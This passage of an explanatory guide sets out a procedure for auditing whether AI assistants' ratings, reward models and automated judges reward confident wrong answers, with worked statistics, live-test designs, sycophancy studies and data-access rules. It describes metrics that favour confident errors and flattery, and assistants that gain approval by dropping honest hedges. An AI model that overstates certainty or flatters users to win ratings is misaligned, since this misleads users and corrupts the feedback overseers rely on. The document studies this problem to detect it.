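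### Step 3: Estimate the premium separately for right and wrong answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose between the confident and hedged versions of 1,000 wrong answers, and the confident version wins 620 times, or 62%. The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{1000}} \approx 0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 59% and 65%. Among 1,000 right answers, the confident version wins 700 times, or 70%, again plus or minus about 3 points.

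The most important figure is the 62% of cases in which the metric favoured the confident version of a wrong answer. A good metric would do so less than half the time, so this one rewards confident errors. The 70% for right answers isn't necessarily a fault, since a plain right answer is more useful than a hedged one if the assistant had good reason to be sure.

The difference of 8 points, plus or minus about 4, suggests that some raters notice the errors and mark down confidence when it is misplaced. But too few do so to reverse the preference. Other combinations would mean something else:

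| Confident version wins when wrong | Confident version wins when right | What the metric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 70% | Confidence in general, and slightly more when the answer is right |
| 62% | 62% | Confidence, regardless of accuracy |
| 40% | 70% | Confidence when the answer is right and hedging when it is wrong |
| 40% | 40% | Hedging, regardless of accuracy |

The two figures also show when an assistant would gain by hedging. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 62% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.49 points and a 70% win rate to 0.85. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, dropping the hedge changes the expected score by

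$$0.85p + 0.49(1-p).$$

This is positive for every $p$, so the assistant gains by dropping the hedge however unsure it is. In the third row of the table, a wrong answer would instead lose about 0.41 points without its hedge, so the assistant would gain by hedging whenever its chance of being right was below about one third. These figures assume that the score gap is similar across questions.

The margin of error also holds only if the 2,000 judgements are independent. If each rater judges 20 pairs and some raters consistently dislike hedges, judgements by the same rater will be correlated. Even a correlation of 0.05 would widen the margin from 3 points to about 4, so it is better to recruit many raters for a few pairs each.

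### Step 4: Optimise mildly against the metric

*Reward Bias Substitution* showed, using a small Llama model, that a metric's bias may not reach the assistant. Best-of-N selection, with $N$ between about 4 and 16, is a quick way to test whether it does. Much larger values would increasingly favour replies that exploit quirks in the metric, which is a different problem. If the metric is human choice, raters can pick the best of four drafts in three comparisons.

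The auditor should separately analyse questions on which no draft is right. When some drafts are right, confident errors may become rarer simply because the metric scores good answers highly, even if it also rewards confidence. When all the attempted answers are wrong, the only drafts to choose from are confident errors, hedged errors and abstentions.

Sharma and colleagues compared one of Anthropic's reward models with two imaginary selectors, one that avoided the harmful kind of reply whenever possible and one that chose it whenever possible. An audit can make the same comparison. Suppose that 40% of an assistant's drafts on the questions it can't answer are confident errors, and that one of four drafts is selected for each question. Avoiding confident errors whenever possible would still leave them in about 3% of the selected replies, because all four drafts would sometimes be confident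 errors (0.4⁴). Choosing them whenever possible would raise the share to 87%, and ignoring confidence would leave it at 40%. If selecting by the metric under audit gives a share of 50%, the metric favours confident errors, but much less than it could.

Best-of-N only chooses among replies the assistant already writes, but training can teach the assistant new ones. If the share of confident errors rises in this test, the company should therefore train a small copy of the assistant on the metric and count the confident errors again.

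### Step 5: Check the truth in a live test

In the last step, the company randomly assigns users to two versions of the assistant that differ only in how readily they hedge or abstain. It records ratings and return visits, and checks a random sample of each version's factual replies for confident errors, whether or not users rated them. If about 20% of factual replies are confident errors, checking 2,000 per version would measure the difference in error rates to within about 2.5 percentage points.

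Each reply in the sample needs one label for whether it is true and another for whether it expresses doubt. From these, the auditor can calculate the rate of confident errors and check whether hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones. Flattery and padding also need separate labels. *BiasReducer* (2026) contains instructions for an automated judge that treat sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary length as separate faults.

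The judge's test for unsupported confidence can't replace a fact check. The judge looks for an answer that states a conclusion with more certainty than "the evidence or reasoning it gives can support". It might therefore flag a correct answer of "1950" because no evidence comes with it, and pass a false date that has a persuasive invented explanation.

The company also has to choose its usage figures carefully. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's tests of chat models, measures success mainly by how many people use the product in each period and how much those people use it on average. The second measure can rise when people leave. Suppose 100 users send an average of 20 messages each, and the 20 least active, who send five each, quit. The average among the rest is then nearly 24, although total use has fallen. Measures that include everyone originally assigned to a version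 avoid this problem.

Finally, the company should ask users again later what they thought of the answers, though time alone may not be enough for them to discover mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant in five conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without this feedback, they did not learn from the assistant's record, and it persuaded them 38% of the time if it was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong.

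The follow-up should show a random half of the users the verified answer before they rate the original reply again. The difference between the two halves' ratings shows how much of the approval depended on errors users hadn't noticed. Since a correction may also drive people away, the company should measure retention among users it doesn't contact.

People's approval of an assistant can diverge from how much it helps them, even when it makes no factual errors. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), about 200 people wrote emails with feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and another 200 discussed policy questions with one. In a separate test, the version told to put accuracy first kept to the truth under pressure on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Participants still found the accuracy-first version less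 respectful and less satisfying. An automated grader blinded to the version used found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

A company that looked only at satisfaction would have rejected the more accurate version. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed modest differences in the emails. The study also varied how readily the assistant agreed with users, not how often it hedged.

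### What carries over from audits of recommenders

Like audits of recommenders, this procedure needs a comparison version, an independent measure of value and, ideally, a group of users from whom the company withholds a change for months. It differs mainly because assistants generate their answers, auditors can often check whether those answers are true, and conversations are private.

Assistants have no natural baseline like Twitter's chronological feed, so the auditor has to build one. But it is easier to isolate what an assistant's metric rewards, because the auditor can produce the same answer with and without a hedge. Recommenders choose among posts that other people have written, so an auditor can't make a post less angry without altering someone's words.

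Auditors can also measure the value of an assistant's answers independently by checking whether they are true. For example, they can look up the year of Brier's paper, whereas the Twitter audit had to rely on which tweets people wanted. Much personal advice can't be checked this way, so auditors have to use outcomes or considered judgements instead.

Long comparisons matter for assistants, as they did in Facebook's test of clickbait, but they are hard to interpret because companies update assistants often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. A group of users kept on the original version would have missed all five, so comparing their behaviour with other users' would reveal little about the effect of hedging. A company should instead give this group every update except the change in how the assistant expresses doubt.

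Privacy is a bigger obstacle than in audits of social media, where many posts are public. Sharma and colleagues used automated summaries to avoid reading users' conversations, and they examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what the same person did in later ones. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team's historical analysis used conversations that people had rated, which the company keeps longer. A company that wants to ask users about an answer a month later has to plan the follow-up and get their consent before it deletes the original conversation.

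### What can distort the results?

Thumbs ratings come from users who choose to give them, and that group can change. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's rated data during 2025, but couldn't tell whether Claude had changed or different people were giving ratings. They suggest that better models may make fewer basic mistakes, so complaints about those become rarer and everything else makes up a larger share of the ratings. Surveying randomly chosen users would help, as it does for recommender systems.

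Unless an auditor compares answers to equally difficult questions, users can appear to prefer confident answers when they don't. Suppose that hedging has no effect on ratings, and that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers to easy questions and 50% of answers to hard ones. If 90% of plain answers but only 20% of hedged ones are to easy questions, plain answers will have 77% approval and hedged ones 56%. A company that saw this 21-point gap might wrongly tell its assistant to hedge less.

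Automated judges may share the bias under audit, since they are language models too. A judge that is more likely to accept confident text will miss some confident errors. The auditor can test for this with the matched answers from the first step, because the auditor already knows which are right. If the judge accepts more of the wrong answers when they have no hedge, it isn't fit to label the live sample. Giving it the correct answer, or removing the hedges before it judges the facts, should reduce the problem. People should still check some of its labels.

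### Tests that punish good behaviour

An audit can also wrongly count desirable behaviour as a fault, as when a sycophancy test may penalise an assistant for disagreeing politely. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied conversational receptiveness, which means showing a willingness to engage with someone's view even while disagreeing. "I can understand why you like the poem. However, I think it has important flaws" is receptive but not deferential. Hedging is a recognised sign of receptiveness, so a test that penalises receptive language may also penalise honest doubt.

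The researchers used Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and the top-ranked comment said the poster was in the wrong. They scored human and AI replies on four common indicators of sycophancy, such as validating the user and being indirect. Among replies that told the poster they were wrong, the total sycophancy score correlated at 0.64 with receptiveness. When a model rewrote the human comments to be more receptive, 97.9% kept the same verdict but their sycophancy scores rose sharply, which suggests that the scores largely reflected how the replies were phrased.

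Two hundred people then compared original replies with more receptive versions that reached the same verdict. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrites. The preference was just as clear among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. The gain was only 0.13 points for AI-written replies, which were already more receptive. Higher approval therefore doesn't always mean that an assistant has given in to the user.

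Isley and colleagues propose testing whether the verdict changes when the user tells the story instead of a neutral third party. A score of 0.5 means the user's perspective makes no difference on balance, and a higher score means the model favours the user. Three leading models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Instructions to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When these two models reached a verdict and then reworded it, they became much more receptive but scored only 0.48 and 0.50.

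The study covers only moral advice, and its automated measure of receptiveness correlated at only 0.48 with human ratings. But the same reasoning applies to an audit of confident errors. An audit that counted hedges without checking the answers would reward an assistant for adding "I think" to everything or, if it treated hedges as faults, penalise one that is right to be unsure.

### Who has access to the data?

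Outsiders can carry out most of the procedure on open models, but only companies can apply all of it to their own products.

| Step | What outsiders can do | What needs the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build matched answers | All of it | Nothing |
| 2. Collect ratings or scores | Test open reward models and recruit raters | Its own reward models, raters and user feedback |
| 3. Estimate the premium | Analyse any results they can obtain | Releasing results from its own metrics |
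| 4. Optimise mildly | Test open models and metrics | Scores from its private metrics |
| 5. Run a live test | Run small studies with volunteers | Random assignment of real users and data on who returns |

Outsiders also have to test the chatbot that the public uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that results from the interface for software developers may not hold for the chatbot. The researchers automated the chatbots' web pages, but limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take about 20 hours. Companies' terms of service may forbid such automation even for research.

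Company publications cover only parts of the procedure. OpenAI describes its safety testing for big launches in documents called system cards, and in 2025 it promised to list known limitations with smaller updates too. Tests of a finished model don't show what the metrics behind it reward. Li and colleagues at Meta report on 27 A/B tests, but they withhold the models, dates and most details of the formula, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. They also checked whether their system predicted engagement, not whether engaging answers were true. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions for their automated classifiers, which would let other companies examine their own ratings the same way.

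European law may soon make more of this data available. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that OpenAI will have to share data with regulators and approved researchers, in addition to the yearly risk assessments and audits the law already requires of the largest platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

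How much of ChatGPT this covers is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which many conversations never use. They argue that the chat function could still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. Approved researchers can request internal data only to study risks to society as a whole, such as those to public health or elections. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

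A request about confident errors would probably have to concern one of these risks. For instance, researchers could ask OpenAI how often users shown two answers to a health question prefer the unhedged one to the hedged one. They would also need the text of both answers, or a trusted party inside the company to check them, because the votes alone don't show which answers were wrong.
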